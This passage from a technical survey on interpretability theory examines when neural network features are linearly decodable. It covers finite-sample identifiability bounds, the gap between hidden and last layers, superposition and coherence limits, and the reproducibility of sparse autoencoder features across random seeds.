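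HaoChen and colleagues compare a network's loss on the sample with its loss on the whole distribution. The network's shared weights limit the functions it can compute, which keeps the two losses close. Showing instead that a graph built from the sample resembles the true graph would need exponentially many images, because two images in a dataset almost never share an altered version, so the sample graph has almost no links between images. Language has the same problem of sparse data, since long contexts rarely recur. But the last step of the proof, which infers accurate features from a nearly minimal loss and a large spectral gap, relies on the squared loss. The same inference fails for the usual next-token prediction loss, as the swapped clusters showed.

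*On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Lyu and Fu, 2022) bounds how much a network trained on finite data still mixes latent factors. It assumes that the factors are independent given an observed auxiliary variable, such as the time of a recording. The network learns to tell real pairs of data and auxiliary variable from shuffled pairs. With unlimited data, each coordinate of its representation depends on a single factor. If the network can express the ideal solution, the bound on the average squared measure of remaining mixing shrinks like N^(−1/4) with N examples. The constants in the bound are large. If the network's output can reach 10 in either direction, the first step of the proof alone multiplies the error by about 22,000.

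This theorem does not establish linearity, because a coordinate can be any reversible function of its factor. If a factor s has a standard Gaussian distribution and the network stores s³, the factor is perfectly separated, but a linear probe on that coordinate explains only 60% of the variance in s.

Lyu and Fu tested the theory on two factors with 5,000 and 10,000 examples. In one setting, recovery improved as the network grew from 4 to 64 units per layer and then declined. Their bound predicts this trade-off, because a larger network can express a better solution but can also fit noise in the sample more easily. The benefit of width that Roeder and colleagues found may therefore depend on having enough data.

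A newer theorem gives a faster rate for the same problem. Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, who is not the Jiang behind the results on gradient descent, derives a sample size proportional to

(d + log(1/δ)) / (ε²Δ),

where d is the number of factors, Δ measures how informative the auxiliary variable is, and ε is the shortfall from a perfect average correlation between recovered and true factors. A matching lower bound shows that no method can improve on this rate under the same assumptions.

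The theorem's main version covers the network with the lowest loss on the sample. Jiang extends it to stochastic gradient descent under a condition that rules out points where training can get stuck at a high loss. In theory, the error falls like n^(−0.5), where n is the sample size, but the best exponent in experiments with 15 configurations was −0.0014. At that rate, a thousand times as much data reduces the error by 1%, compared with 97% in theory. Jiang attributes the gap to training for a finite number of steps. A sample-size theorem for the exact minimum can therefore predict the results of training poorly.

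Causal representation learning tries to recover latent factors that influence one another, using data from several environments with interventions on some of the factors. According to Acartürk, Varıcı and colleagues (2024), earlier guarantees covered only unlimited data. Their paper, *Sample Complexity of Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, gives a sample size of order ((1/ε) log(1/δ))⁴ for recovering the factors to within ε, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 multiplies the required sample by about 41.

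That result requires at least as many environments as factors, up to a constant. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) needs only about log d environments for d factors, because each intervention can freeze many factors at once. For every pair of factors, some environment must freeze the first but not the second, and another must do the reverse. Under this condition, 13 environments with interventions can distinguish 1,000 factors.

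Lee, Jin and Aragam find each factor's direction by intersecting subspaces. Suppose there are three factors, and the third is fixed in one environment. The data from that environment vary only within the plane of the first two. If the second is fixed in another environment, the data there vary only within the plane of the first and third. The two planes meet in a line, which is the direction of the first factor. But planes estimated from samples of high-dimensional data almost always meet only at the origin, so the Davis-Kahan bound alone is not enough. They therefore project vectors onto each plane in turn and count the directions that keep nearly all their length.

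There are p observed variables, and any environment with interventions has at most r unfrozen factors. With probability at least 1 − 1/(pn), the average error in the factors' directions is at most of order √(r log(pn)/n). If r = 500, p = 4,000 and n is a million, this is about 0.1, ignoring constants that depend on how well separated the directions are. Both causal results assume that the data are a linear function of the factors, so they don't explain how a network makes a nonlinear property linear. They also apply to purpose-built estimators rather than trained networks.

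| Result | Quantity bounded | Extra data needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|
| HaoChen and colleagues | Extra probe error for class labels | 4 times |
| Lyu and Fu | Average squared mixing of factors | 16 times |
| Jiang | Shortfall in average correlation | 4 times |
| Acartürk and colleagues | Error in recovered factors | 16 times |
| Lee, Jin and Aragam | Error in the factors' directions | About 4 times |

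In all five, the probability in the main guarantee is over the random draw of the data. None bounds the probability that a network's random starting weights lead to a representation without linear structure.

### Frequency in trained language models

Some evidence from real models is consistent with sampling noise. Bangachev and colleagues compared language models with text-embedding models, which turn texts into vectors, by measuring how often two models gave a word the same nearest neighbours. The models agreed more on common words. Across groups of 500 words, agreement fell roughly linearly with 1/√f, where f is the words' frequency, as it would if estimation error caused the disagreement. The trend persisted among words of one type, such as nouns, and among single-token words. But the models had at most 4 billion parameters, and they could also agree because they share errors, for example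 from training on the same text.

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) measured linear structure directly in the language models GPT-J, OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B. They tested about two dozen factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. For each relation, they used eight examples to estimate a linear map, plus a constant, from the subject's vector in a middle layer to the final vector that predicts the object. They then used the map to edit the subject's vector, trying to make the model give a different answer, such as that Miles Davis played the guitar instead of the trumpet. The share of successful edits is the relation's causality score.

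In the OLMo models, causality had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the subject and object occurred together in the training text. The correlations with the frequency of the subject or object alone were lower, at 0.66 and 0.59. Average causality exceeded 0.9 for relations whose pairs occurred together, on average, more than a certain number of times:

| Model | Average co-occurrences per pair |
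|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | About 1,000 |
| GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters | About 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | About 4,000 |

Relations that passed the threshold early in training tended to have a good linear map by then. At the other extreme, stars and their constellations occurred together about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but the causality score was only 44%. The model can therefore give correct answers even when no single linear map works for the whole relation.

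The survey by Lee and colleagues lists only this study as an analysis of when the linear representation hypothesis holds. Its thresholds are useful for deciding which relations to test, but they are not a guarantee. Merullo and colleagues did not vary the frequencies, and frequent relations may differ from rare ones in other ways, such as how consistently people write about them. They also found that linear maps sometimes form below the thresholds. The thresholds are averages over a relation, so they may not hold for a particular pair, and three models are too few to estimate δ.

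Sampling noise alone is also unlikely to explain the thresholds. A count of 1,000 has a typical error of only 3%, so the text gives a fairly accurate frequency for such a pair. And sampling noise doesn't depend on model size, yet OLMo-1B needed about four times as many co-occurrences as OLMo-7B. Capacity or the speed of learning may matter more. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by retraining a model after adding or removing sentences about one relation and keeping everything else the same.

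## Extending the result to hidden layers

Most theorems about trained networks concern the last layer, but probes and steering usually work best in the middle. Lee and colleagues surveyed studies in which both methods peaked in the middle layers for sentiment and declined towards the output. The same was true of political perspective. A study of six properties, including truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy, found that both methods worked best at layer 15 of a 28-layer model. Experiments that found nonlinear representations most often found them in the last layer.

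Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem. The mismatch may arise partly because the last layer only has to hold what affects the next token. Whether a film review is hostile matters little when the next token is the second half of a word, so the last layer can drop that information while the middle layers keep it for later tokens. The last-layer theorems do not guarantee that a feature is present if it has no effect on the predictions.

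### Why the last-layer proof does not transfer

The last-layer proof works because the log-odds between tokens are linear in the final embedding, so a nonlinear change to the directions that affect the predictions would change the predictions too. A later layer can undo such a change in a hidden layer.

Suppose layer 10 of a network stores two independent standard Gaussian features, a and b, in two coordinates. A second network stores (a, b + 3a²) instead. Its next layer subtracts 3a² from the second coordinate, and from there on the two networks are identical, so they make the same predictions for every input. A linear probe at layer 10 recovers b exactly in the first network, but the best linear probe in the second explains only 1/19 of the variance in b, or about 5%, because 3a² has 18 times the variance of b.

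Predictions alone therefore cannot show that a hidden layer is linear. A proof has to limit what the later layers can compute, or show that training avoids networks like the second one.

### Limiting how much the later layers distort

Nelson and colleagues limit the later layers. They split a network into f, which turns an input into a hidden representation, and g, which turns that representation into an output. They assume that all optimal networks give the same outputs and that g never sends two representations to the same output. They also assume that g is smooth and changes the distance between nearby points by at most a factor of 1 + L, and that the representations fill a convex region. The hidden representations of any two optimal networks then agree, after a rotation, reflection and shift, to within

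c √(2L + L²) Δ,

where Δ is the largest distance between two representations and c is the same constant as in their bound for autoencoders.

The proof goes from the first network's representation to the shared output, then backwards through the second network's g to that network's representation. Each step changes distances by at most a factor of 1 + L, so the two together change them by at most (1 + L)², which is 1 + 2L + L². The square root comes from a theorem by Alestalo, Trotsenko and Väisälä, which shows that a map that nearly preserves distances is close to one that preserves them exactly.

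For L = 0.1 the root is 0.46, and for L = 1 it is 1.73, so in three dimensions the bound on the disagreement is 8.6Δ and 33Δ respectively. These bounds are uninformative because, if both representations have diameter Δ, shifting one so that the two networks' vectors for a single input coincide already brings the vectors for every other input within 2Δ of each other. The bound is smaller than 2Δ only if L is below about 0.006, and c is no smaller in higher dimensions. In the example with 3a², L is at least 5.2, because the layer that undoes the change stretches some distances near a = 1 by a factor of 6.2.

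Language models raise further difficulties. Nelson and colleagues take the final embedding as the output, but the proof requires outputs that match exactly, and equal predictions determine the embedding only up to an invertible linear map. The log-ratios between token probabilities do match exactly, but using them as the output makes the unembeddings part of g, so L must also account for their distortion. Later layers also combine activations from different tokens, so g is a function of the hidden representation only if that representation includes all of those activations.

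Nelson and colleagues tested the theorem on pairs of small autoencoders trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Each autoencoder compressed an image to two numbers. Its weight matrices preserved lengths, so only the leaky ReLU between layers, which multiplies negative numbers by a constant α, could distort distances. The decoder's distortion is at most 1/α³, which is 1.37 for α = 0.9 and 8 for α = 0.5.

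When the measured distortion was smaller, the two networks in a pair agreed more closely once aligned by the best rotation, reflection and shift. The relationship was consistent with the predicted square-root curve. But Nelson and colleagues fitted the curve's height and offset to the data, so the experiment supports the direction of the effect more than the size of the bound. Close agreement at α = 1 is also unsurprising, because the networks are then entirely linear.

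L is hard to measure in a large model, which Nelson and colleagues call the main limitation of their work. For the digits, they tried ten random directions at each of 1,000 points. But the theorem depends on the worst direction at the worst point, and in 4,000 dimensions ten random directions would almost certainly miss a single direction that the later layers flatten. They argue that common training techniques make networks nearly preserve distances. But even if the later layers scaled every small change by a factor between 0.9 and 1.1, L would be about 0.11, which is too large for the bound to be useful.

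The success of probes in middle layers is a reason to doubt the assumption. If the middle layers hold features that are missing from the last layer, g maps clearly different representations to nearly the same output, so L is enormous.

The hidden representations of separately trained masked autoencoders, which have nonlinear decoders, agree better up to a linear map than up to the rigid motion in the theorem. Nelson and colleagues aligned the representations of two pairs of these networks using the best rigid motion and rescaling, and found errors of 0.109 and 0.104 times the largest distance. When they allowed any linear map, the errors fell to 0.036 and 0.048, and agreement up to a linear map is enough for probes.

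Even a tight version of the theorem would establish only statistical identifiability, meaning that optimal networks agree with each other. If every optimal network stored (a, b + 3a²), they would all agree, yet no linear probe could read b well from any of them. As with the last-layer theorem, a probe that works on one network would have a counterpart on the others, but here the counterpart's error could be larger by up to the length of the original probe's weight vector times the disagreement between the networks. Someone would still have to prove that the feature is linear in at least one network.

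### Do linear connections force features to be linear?

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) argues that the transformer architecture itself makes features linear. Parts of a transformer communicate through fixed matrices, including the unembedding matrix. Each attention head moves information between tokens by multiplying activations by a matrix and adding the result to the residual stream at another token.

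Their Invariant Subspace Necessity theorem applies to features that they call communicable. A feature F is communicable if it has the same value in at least two contexts and if some fixed weight vector φ satisfies

φ·Wh(c) = r(F(c)) for every context c,

where h(c) is the activation vector, W is one of the matrices, and r is some function of the feature's value. The theorem concludes that the part of h(c) relevant to the feature lies in a single subspace that is the same for all contexts.

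The proof sets w = Wᵀφ, so that w·h(c) = r(F(c)). Contexts with the same feature value then have the same value of w·h(c), and the line through w can serve as the subspace. But w is a linear probe, and the definition of a communicable feature already assumes that a linear function can read the feature. The theorem restates this assumption in terms of subspaces. The definition also needs a condition that r gives different numbers for different feature values. Without this condition, every repeated feature is communicable, because φ = 0 and r = 0 satisfy the definition.

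To say something new about hidden layers, the theorem would have to show that any feature passing through a matrix is linearly decodable, which is false. In the example above, an attention head could copy both a and b + 3a² to another token, where a later nonlinear layer could compute b. The feature b would then pass through a linear connection without being linearly decodable on either side. Saurez and colleagues allow exceptions for features that work through nonlinear gating, such as the choice of which tokens a head attends to, but the exceptions have to include every feature that a later nonlinear layer decodes.

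Saurez and colleagues' own experiment shows why the result may not extend to hidden layers. They trained a two-layer transformer to do division modulo 97, but replaced the unembedding matrix with a small nonlinear network. In one run this network gave the right answer about 95% of the time, while a linear probe on the same activations did so about 20% of the time. Guessing would succeed about 1% of the time. In some other runs the embeddings formed circles, and the linear probe succeeded. They conclude that a linear readout constrains the representation it reads. That is reasonable for the last layer, but every hidden layer of an ordinary transformer is followed by nonlinear layers, as the layer they probed was.

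Their measurements on language models are more informative than the theorem. They used the activations for class names such as "France" as directions, and classified phrases such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower" by comparing them with those directions. In LLaMA3-8B, this method was right 83% of the time for five countries, 84% for six classes of animal and 52% for six emotions, without training on labelled examples. These figures are for the best of the model's 1,024 attention heads in each task, so they show that some heads have this structure but not that the architecture requires it.

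### Curves inside a subspace

A feature can be linearly decodable without having a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles, and that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to add days and months. Co-occurrence counts can produce these circles, so a circle may faithfully reproduce a regularity in the data.

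Whether the circle counts as linear depends on the definition. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around it. They lie in a plane, so the subspace version of the claim holds. A linear probe with one score per day also classifies the days without error, because each day's point scores highest along that day's direction. But the best least-squares linear fit to the label "Monday" explains only a third of the label's variance.

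The constant-offset version fails because the steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Thursday to Friday point in nearly opposite directions (their cosine is −0.90). Moving one day forward is a rotation of the plane, which is a linear map but not a fixed displacement.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) measured how much the curves matter. They asked Llama 3.1 8B simple questions, such as what day comes four days after Monday, and averaged the layer 28 activations for each answer. They drew a smooth curve through these averages and another through the corresponding output probabilities. The table gives the correlation between distances along the output curve and two kinds of distance between activations.

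| Concept | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

A theorem that places a concept in a subspace therefore omits useful information about which points of the subspace the network occupies. For the days of the week, it may occupy only seven small regions. Engels and colleagues reported that their circles reflect continuous time, with "early" and "late" moving a day towards its neighbours. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with sentences that combined a day and a clock time. It found that 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the days. Within the plane, the clock time moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring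 days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. For this plane, s(x) should therefore probably be the identity of the day rather than a continuous position in the week.

Gupta and colleagues also examined about 33,000 excerpts of web text ending in the name of a day. The typical scatter within a day was 0.65 of the circle's radius, which is large compared with the distance of 0.90 between neighbouring days. Most of this scatter came from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days together. Subtracting the shift for each text reduced the scatter to 0.23. A linear probe has only one constant term, so it cannot subtract a different shift for each text unless the shift can be read from other directions in the activation space. A probe that works on template sentences could therefore do much worse on natural text.

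*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a generalized helix, or spiral, and use it for addition. A simple helix for the number n has the coordinates n, cos(2πn/10) and sin(2πn/10). A linear probe can read the number's size from the first coordinate and its last digit from the other two.

Adding two numbers on such a helix requires a nonlinear step. If x and y are the angles of the two numbers, then cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, which contains products of the coordinates. The two numbers and their sum can all have linear representations even though the layers that add them compute a nonlinear function. A proof for hidden layers therefore should not assume that the map from one layer to the next is linear.

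### A code that no linear map can read

Networks can also store information in a form that no linear probe can decode. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to memorise and repeat a sequence of tokens. A GRU reads one token at a time and keeps everything it has read in a single activation vector. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 units, distinguished positions in the sequence by magnitude instead of direction, which the paper compares to the layers of an onion.

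A simplified version has two tokens, t₁ and t₂, each equal to 1 or −1, and one activation h = t₁ + 0.1t₂.

| t₁ | t₂ | h |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1.1 |
| −1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.1 |

The sign of h gives t₁. A nonlinear decoder can then subtract t₁ and recover t₂ exactly. But t₂ alternates between −1 and 1 as h increases, so no single threshold separates its two values, and the best linear fit explains only 1% of its variance.

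Because t₂ has only two values, every other way of numbering them is a linear function of the original one. A better choice of s(x) therefore cannot make the claim true here, although it could for the circle of months.

GRUs with 128 or more units instead stored the token at each position in its own linear subspace, although Csordás and colleagues found that these representations were also compatible with onion-like mechanisms. A theorem guaranteeing linear structure in GRUs would therefore need a condition on their width.

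### How the choice of feature decides the verdict

A representation can also look nonlinear because researchers have tested the wrong feature, as happened with OthelloGPT. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained this network to predict legal Othello moves and found that nonlinear probes could recover the board but linear probes did poorly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled the pieces as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. The table gives the accuracy at the earliest layer they measured and at the best one. (The network has eight layers, not seven as Lee and colleagues' survey has it.)

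| Labels | Probe | Earliest layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 90.9% | 99.6% |

The two sets of labels contain the same information once we know whose turn it is. Let m be 1 for a piece of the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's piece, and let p be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The colour of the piece is then mp, with 1 for black and −1 for white. A network can represent both m and p linearly without making their product recoverable by a linear probe.

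Even the 75% accuracy is probably not evidence of a partly linear code for colour. Othello starts with four pieces on 64 squares and each move adds one, so on average about 53% of squares are occupied over a full game. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every piece would therefore be right about 73% of the time.

Colour is therefore not linearly decodable, as *Emergent World Representations* found, but the state of the board is linearly decodable under the labels that Nanda and colleagues used. They warn against projecting human preconceptions onto a network, and say that the natural feature may be "in the eye of the beholder". For example, a network that calculates gravity might store the square of a distance, which is nonlinear in the distance but is the quantity Newton's law needs.

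If we can choose s(x) after seeing the activations, we can set s(x) = h(x), and every representation is then linear with no error. A meaningful guarantee therefore has to determine s(x) from the training distribution. This is possible in Othello because swapping the colours of all the pieces and the player about to move leaves the legal moves unchanged. The next-move distribution depends on which pieces belong to the player about to move, not on their colour.

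## Representing more features than dimensions

A list s(x) that covers every property of the text in a large training corpus has far more entries than a layer has dimensions, since text can be French, sarcastic, in the past tense, about a bridge and so on. A network that represents all these properties as directions must use superposition, in which the directions overlap slightly.

A layer that represents features in superposition cannot satisfy the theorem as stated at the start. Suppose s(x) contains m uncorrelated features of equal variance, and the layer has d dimensions. The best linear probe for each feature explains some share of that feature's variance. Because every probe combines the same d activations, these shares add up to at most d, however the network computes its activations. The average share is at most d/m, which is about 0.4% for a million features in 4,096 dimensions.

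Probes can still detect the features if few are active at once. Suppose 16 of the million features are active, each with strength 1, and their directions are random. A probe along a feature's own direction reads 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, plus interference from the others. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 1/64 in size. These overlaps vary in sign and partly cancel, so 16 of them add up to about 4/64, or 1/16. Interference would have to be eight times larger to push a reading across a threshold of 1/2, so the probe almost never errs. Yet the variance of the interference is about 240 times the variance of the feature, because the feature is almost always absent and its variance is therefore tiny. A guarantee for superposition should therefore bound how often a probe with a threshold is wrong, or the absolute error on each feature.

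### What goes wrong without sparsity

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the need for sparsity with three colours in a plane. Red is at (1, 0), green at (−0.5, 0.87) and blue at (−0.5, −0.87), and a mixture is the sum of these vectors weighted by the amount of each colour. Dark red, with 1/3 red and nothing else, and salmon, with 1 part red and 2/3 each of green and blue, are both at (1/3, 0), so no decoder can tell them apart. If every colour contains at most two of the three components, each point in the plane corresponds to a single colour.

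Even then, no linear probe can recover the amount of red. Black lies at the origin, so a probe that outputs 0 for black has no constant term. The vectors for red, green and blue add up to zero, so the probe's outputs for those three pure colours must too. A probe that outputs 1 for red therefore cannot output 0 for both green and blue. The colours are represented linearly, as sums of fixed vectors, but cannot be decoded linearly.

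### Coherence and the Welch bound

The coherence μ of a set of directions is the largest overlap between any two of them, meaning the largest absolute value of the inner product after scaling every vector to length 1. The Welch bound is a lower limit on the coherence of m directions in d dimensions:

μ ≥ √[(m − d) / (d(m − 1))].

The three colours reach this limit, with a coherence of 1/2. When m is much larger than d, the limit is close to 1/√d, which is 1/64 for 4,096 dimensions.

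Low coherence guarantees that a threshold can separate present features from absent ones, whichever features are active, if few enough are active. Suppose k features are active with strength 1 and the coherence μ is 1/64. An absent feature then has a reading of at most k/64, and a present one has a reading of at least 1 − (k − 1)/64. A threshold separates the two if 2k − 1 is less than 64, so the guarantee covers up to 32 active features. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that this limit is exact for sets of more than d + 1 directions that reach the Welch bound, so no choice of thresholds works for every combination of 33 features in such a set.

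Sets that reach the bound exist only for some values of m and d. Random directions can be drawn for any m and d, but their largest overlaps are larger. A million random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a coherence of about 0.11, and the worst-case theorem for random directions guarantees recovery of only two active features.

### When the active features are random

In the worst case, every active feature shifts a reading in the same direction, and the total interference grows like k/√d. If the active features are a random selection, most of the interference cancels, and the total grows like √(k/d). To keep it below the threshold for all m features at once, √(k/d) must be smaller than about 1/√(log m), so k can be of order d/log m.

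Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove this for directions that have low coherence and cover the space evenly. If each feature is active independently with the same probability, thresholds recover the entire set of active features with high probability when the average set size is up to order d/log m, compared with order √d in the worst case. The recovery probability is over inputs, with the directions fixed, so it is unrelated to the chance that a training run fails.

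The advantage appears only in large layers. The table applies their formulas to a million features in an ideal arrangement that reaches the Welch bound, with a 99% chance of recovering the whole set for a given input.

| Dimensions | Active features, any combination | Active features on average, random combination |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 32 | 16 |
| 16,384 | 65 | 86 |
| 65,536 | 132 | 387 |

At 4,096 dimensions, the theorem for random sets is weaker than the worst-case theorem. It also gives no guarantee if the coherence exceeds about 0.04, so it doesn't cover a million random directions in a layer of that size.

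Real features are not independent either. "King" and "throne" occur together, and if a network gives related features similar directions, their interference adds up instead of cancelling. The capacity for real text is probably between the two results.

### Linear decoding needs more dimensions

These results use each feature's own direction as its probe. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, by Nikhil Garg, Jon Kleinberg and Kenny Peng, is about how many dimensions a layer needs when any probes are allowed. The activation vector is a sum of m feature vectors, each multiplied by a strength between −1 and 1, and at most k of the strengths are non-zero. A decoder has to recover every strength to within ε.

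| Decoder | Dimensions that suffice | Dimensions that are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Order k² log m | Order (k²/log k) log(m/k) |
| Nonlinear | Order k log(m/k) | |

The constants in the linear row depend on ε. In both rows, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. But doubling the number of active features requires roughly four times as many dimensions with linear decoding and twice as many with nonlinear decoding.

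The proof that k² log m dimensions suffice uses random vectors with entries ±1/√d. If the overlap between every two vectors is below ε/k, then k active features cause an error below ε. With a million features and an error limit of 1/2, which is enough to tell 0 from 1, the proof requires about 3,500 dimensions for four active features and 14,000 for eight. A trillion features would require only twice as many dimensions.

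The lower bound is harder because probes and feature vectors can differ. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng consider the table of every probe's response to every feature. Its diagonal entries are close to 1 and its rank is at most d. A theorem of Noga Alon implies that such a table has a large off-diagonal entry if d is small. This also holds for any sufficiently large subset of the features, so many pairs of features interfere. It follows by counting that some probe responds to at least 2k other features by more than ε/k each in absolute value. At least k of these responses have the same sign, so an input that activates those k features gives the probe an error larger than ε.

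A nonlinear decoder can avoid this limit because it estimates all the features together. The standard method searches for the feature strengths with the smallest total absolute value that reproduce the activation vector. Once it has accounted for one feature, that feature no longer disturbs its estimate of another, whereas a linear probe always responds to an interfering feature in the same way. Adding a constant and an increasing activation function such as ReLU to each probe does not remove the limit, so single neurons in the next layer face it too, although several layers together might not.

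Even if activations are proven to be sparse sums of feature vectors, probes can read the features only if the number of active features is small enough, roughly below √d.

These theorems show that suitable feature vectors exist, but none of them involves a training algorithm, so they do not show that a network finds such vectors. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) come closer in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, which bounds the reconstruction loss in the small network that Elhage and colleagues used to study superposition. The upper and lower bounds match closely when inputs are very sparse, but training might not reach the lowest possible loss. In experiments, the network does in certain cases learn directions resembling sets that reach the Welch bound, but nobody has proved that a language model does.

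### Recovering the features without labels

To find the features a network may store in superposition, researchers usually use sparse autoencoders, in which an encoder gives each dictionary entry a strength and a decoder sums the entries' vectors, weighted by those strengths. A dictionary with more entries than dimensions can always supply extra directions, but the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this does not establish that they are the network's own features. A recovery theorem has to rule out other dictionaries that reconstruct the activations equally well.

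Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) prove such a theorem in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* under four main conditions. Each activation contains at most a fixed number of features, all with positive strengths. Features have substantial strength on average when they are present. The feature vectors are nearly orthogonal. Features rarely occur together, meaning that among the activations that contain one feature, the share that also contains any given other feature is far below 1/√m. Any other dictionary that meets these conditions then has nearly the same directions, or splits some of them into several entries that combine to give the original direction.

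The last condition is the least plausible for language. With a million features, the limit on co-occurrence is one in a thousand, and text about Paris mentions France much more often than that. Chen and colleagues simulated 256 features in 48 dimensions, where the limit is 1/16, and found that the recovery rate fell sharply as co-occurrence approached that limit.

They also prove that a simplified training algorithm recovers all the features if their vectors are random and Gaussian. This theorem is about gradient descent, but only for training the autoencoder. It assumes that the language model's activations are already sparse sums of feature vectors, which is part of what we want to prove.

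Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, study an autoencoder without constant terms. They prove that, for simple arrangements such as the triangle of colours, the true feature vectors minimise its reconstruction loss. Even with these vectors, the autoencoder can compute the wrong feature strengths when several features are active. For an input with 0.7 red, 0.5 green and 0.3 blue, the encoder outputs 0.7 − 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.3 for red and zero for green and blue.

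The loss disappears in the limit where at most one feature is active at a time. Cui and colleagues prove that the optimum in this limit is unique and recovers every feature if no two feature vectors have a positive inner product. That condition is restrictive because a d-dimensional space can hold at most 2d such vectors. A layer with 4,096 dimensions could hold at most 8,192 features, far fewer than the exponential numbers in the capacity theorems.

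Sparse shift autoencoders avoid some of these problems by learning from pairs of texts. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". Three of the five concepts differ, and the two shared concepts cancel when one activation is subtracted from the other. The autoencoder reconstructs these differences between activations from as few concept changes as possible.

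Joshi and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the autoencoder recovers each varying concept, up to order and scale, if it reaches the optimum with the right limit on the average number of changes. For each concept, every other concept must change in at least one pair where the first stays fixed, so that no two concepts always change together. The sizes of the changes must also vary continuously. The total number of concepts can exceed the number of dimensions, d, but the vectors of the concepts that vary within pairs must be linearly independent, so at most d concepts can vary, and these are not in superposition. The theorem also assumes the linear representation hypothesis, so it can be used to locate linear features but not to show that a network has them.

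Success in a simulation also depends on how researchers measure it. They usually count a feature as recovered if some dictionary entry has a high cosine similarity with it. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) finds that such an entry can have no causal effect. This can happen when two features are stored in opposite directions. If researchers score by the absolute value of the similarity, one entry matches both features, but an encoder that outputs only positive strengths responds to just one of them.

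### Different seeds find different features

If a sparse autoencoder recovered a network's true features, the random seed that sets its starting weights would not affect which features it learned. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training autoencoders on the same data in the same order and changing only the seed. They paired the learned features of two autoencoders one to one and counted a pair as shared if the two encoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and the two decoder vectors did too.

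Two runs that each trained a 131,000-entry dictionary on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. With about 33,000 entries on Pythia-160M, two runs shared 42%, and with nine seeds about 35% of the features still appeared in only one run. The criterion for a shared feature is lenient, since vectors with a cosine of 0.7 are about 45 degrees apart. Some of the unshared features had good verbal descriptions, so a single run misses features that people would find meaningful. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activation space rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

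More data helps only under further conditions. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) proves that an autoencoder trained on a random fraction of the activations converges to the same features as one trained on all of them, as the total amount of data grows. The proof assumes that every optimal autoencoder has the same features up to their order, and that training approaches the optimum. If both assumptions held for the autoencoders of Paulo and Belrose, those trained from different seeds would learn the same features given enough data. The theorem gives no convergence rate, so it can't be used to calculate how much data is enough.

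Ghosh and colleagues also compared smaller training budgets with a reference run on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that closely matched the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction quality was already near the reference at 25 million. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found reproducible features.

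Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a more favourable interpretation. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature reappeared with a new seed. They used the same cosine limit of 0.7, but only for decoder vectors. On average, a feature reappeared about 75% of the time. The table counts a feature as stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and as unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. TopK autoencoders keep only a fixed number of the largest strengths, JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold for each feature, and the L1 penalty applies to the sum of the strengths.

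| Autoencoder | Active features | Stable | Unstable | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 81.0% | 0.3% | 83.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 62.0% | 3.4% | 88.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 61.9% | 5.3% | 86.2% |
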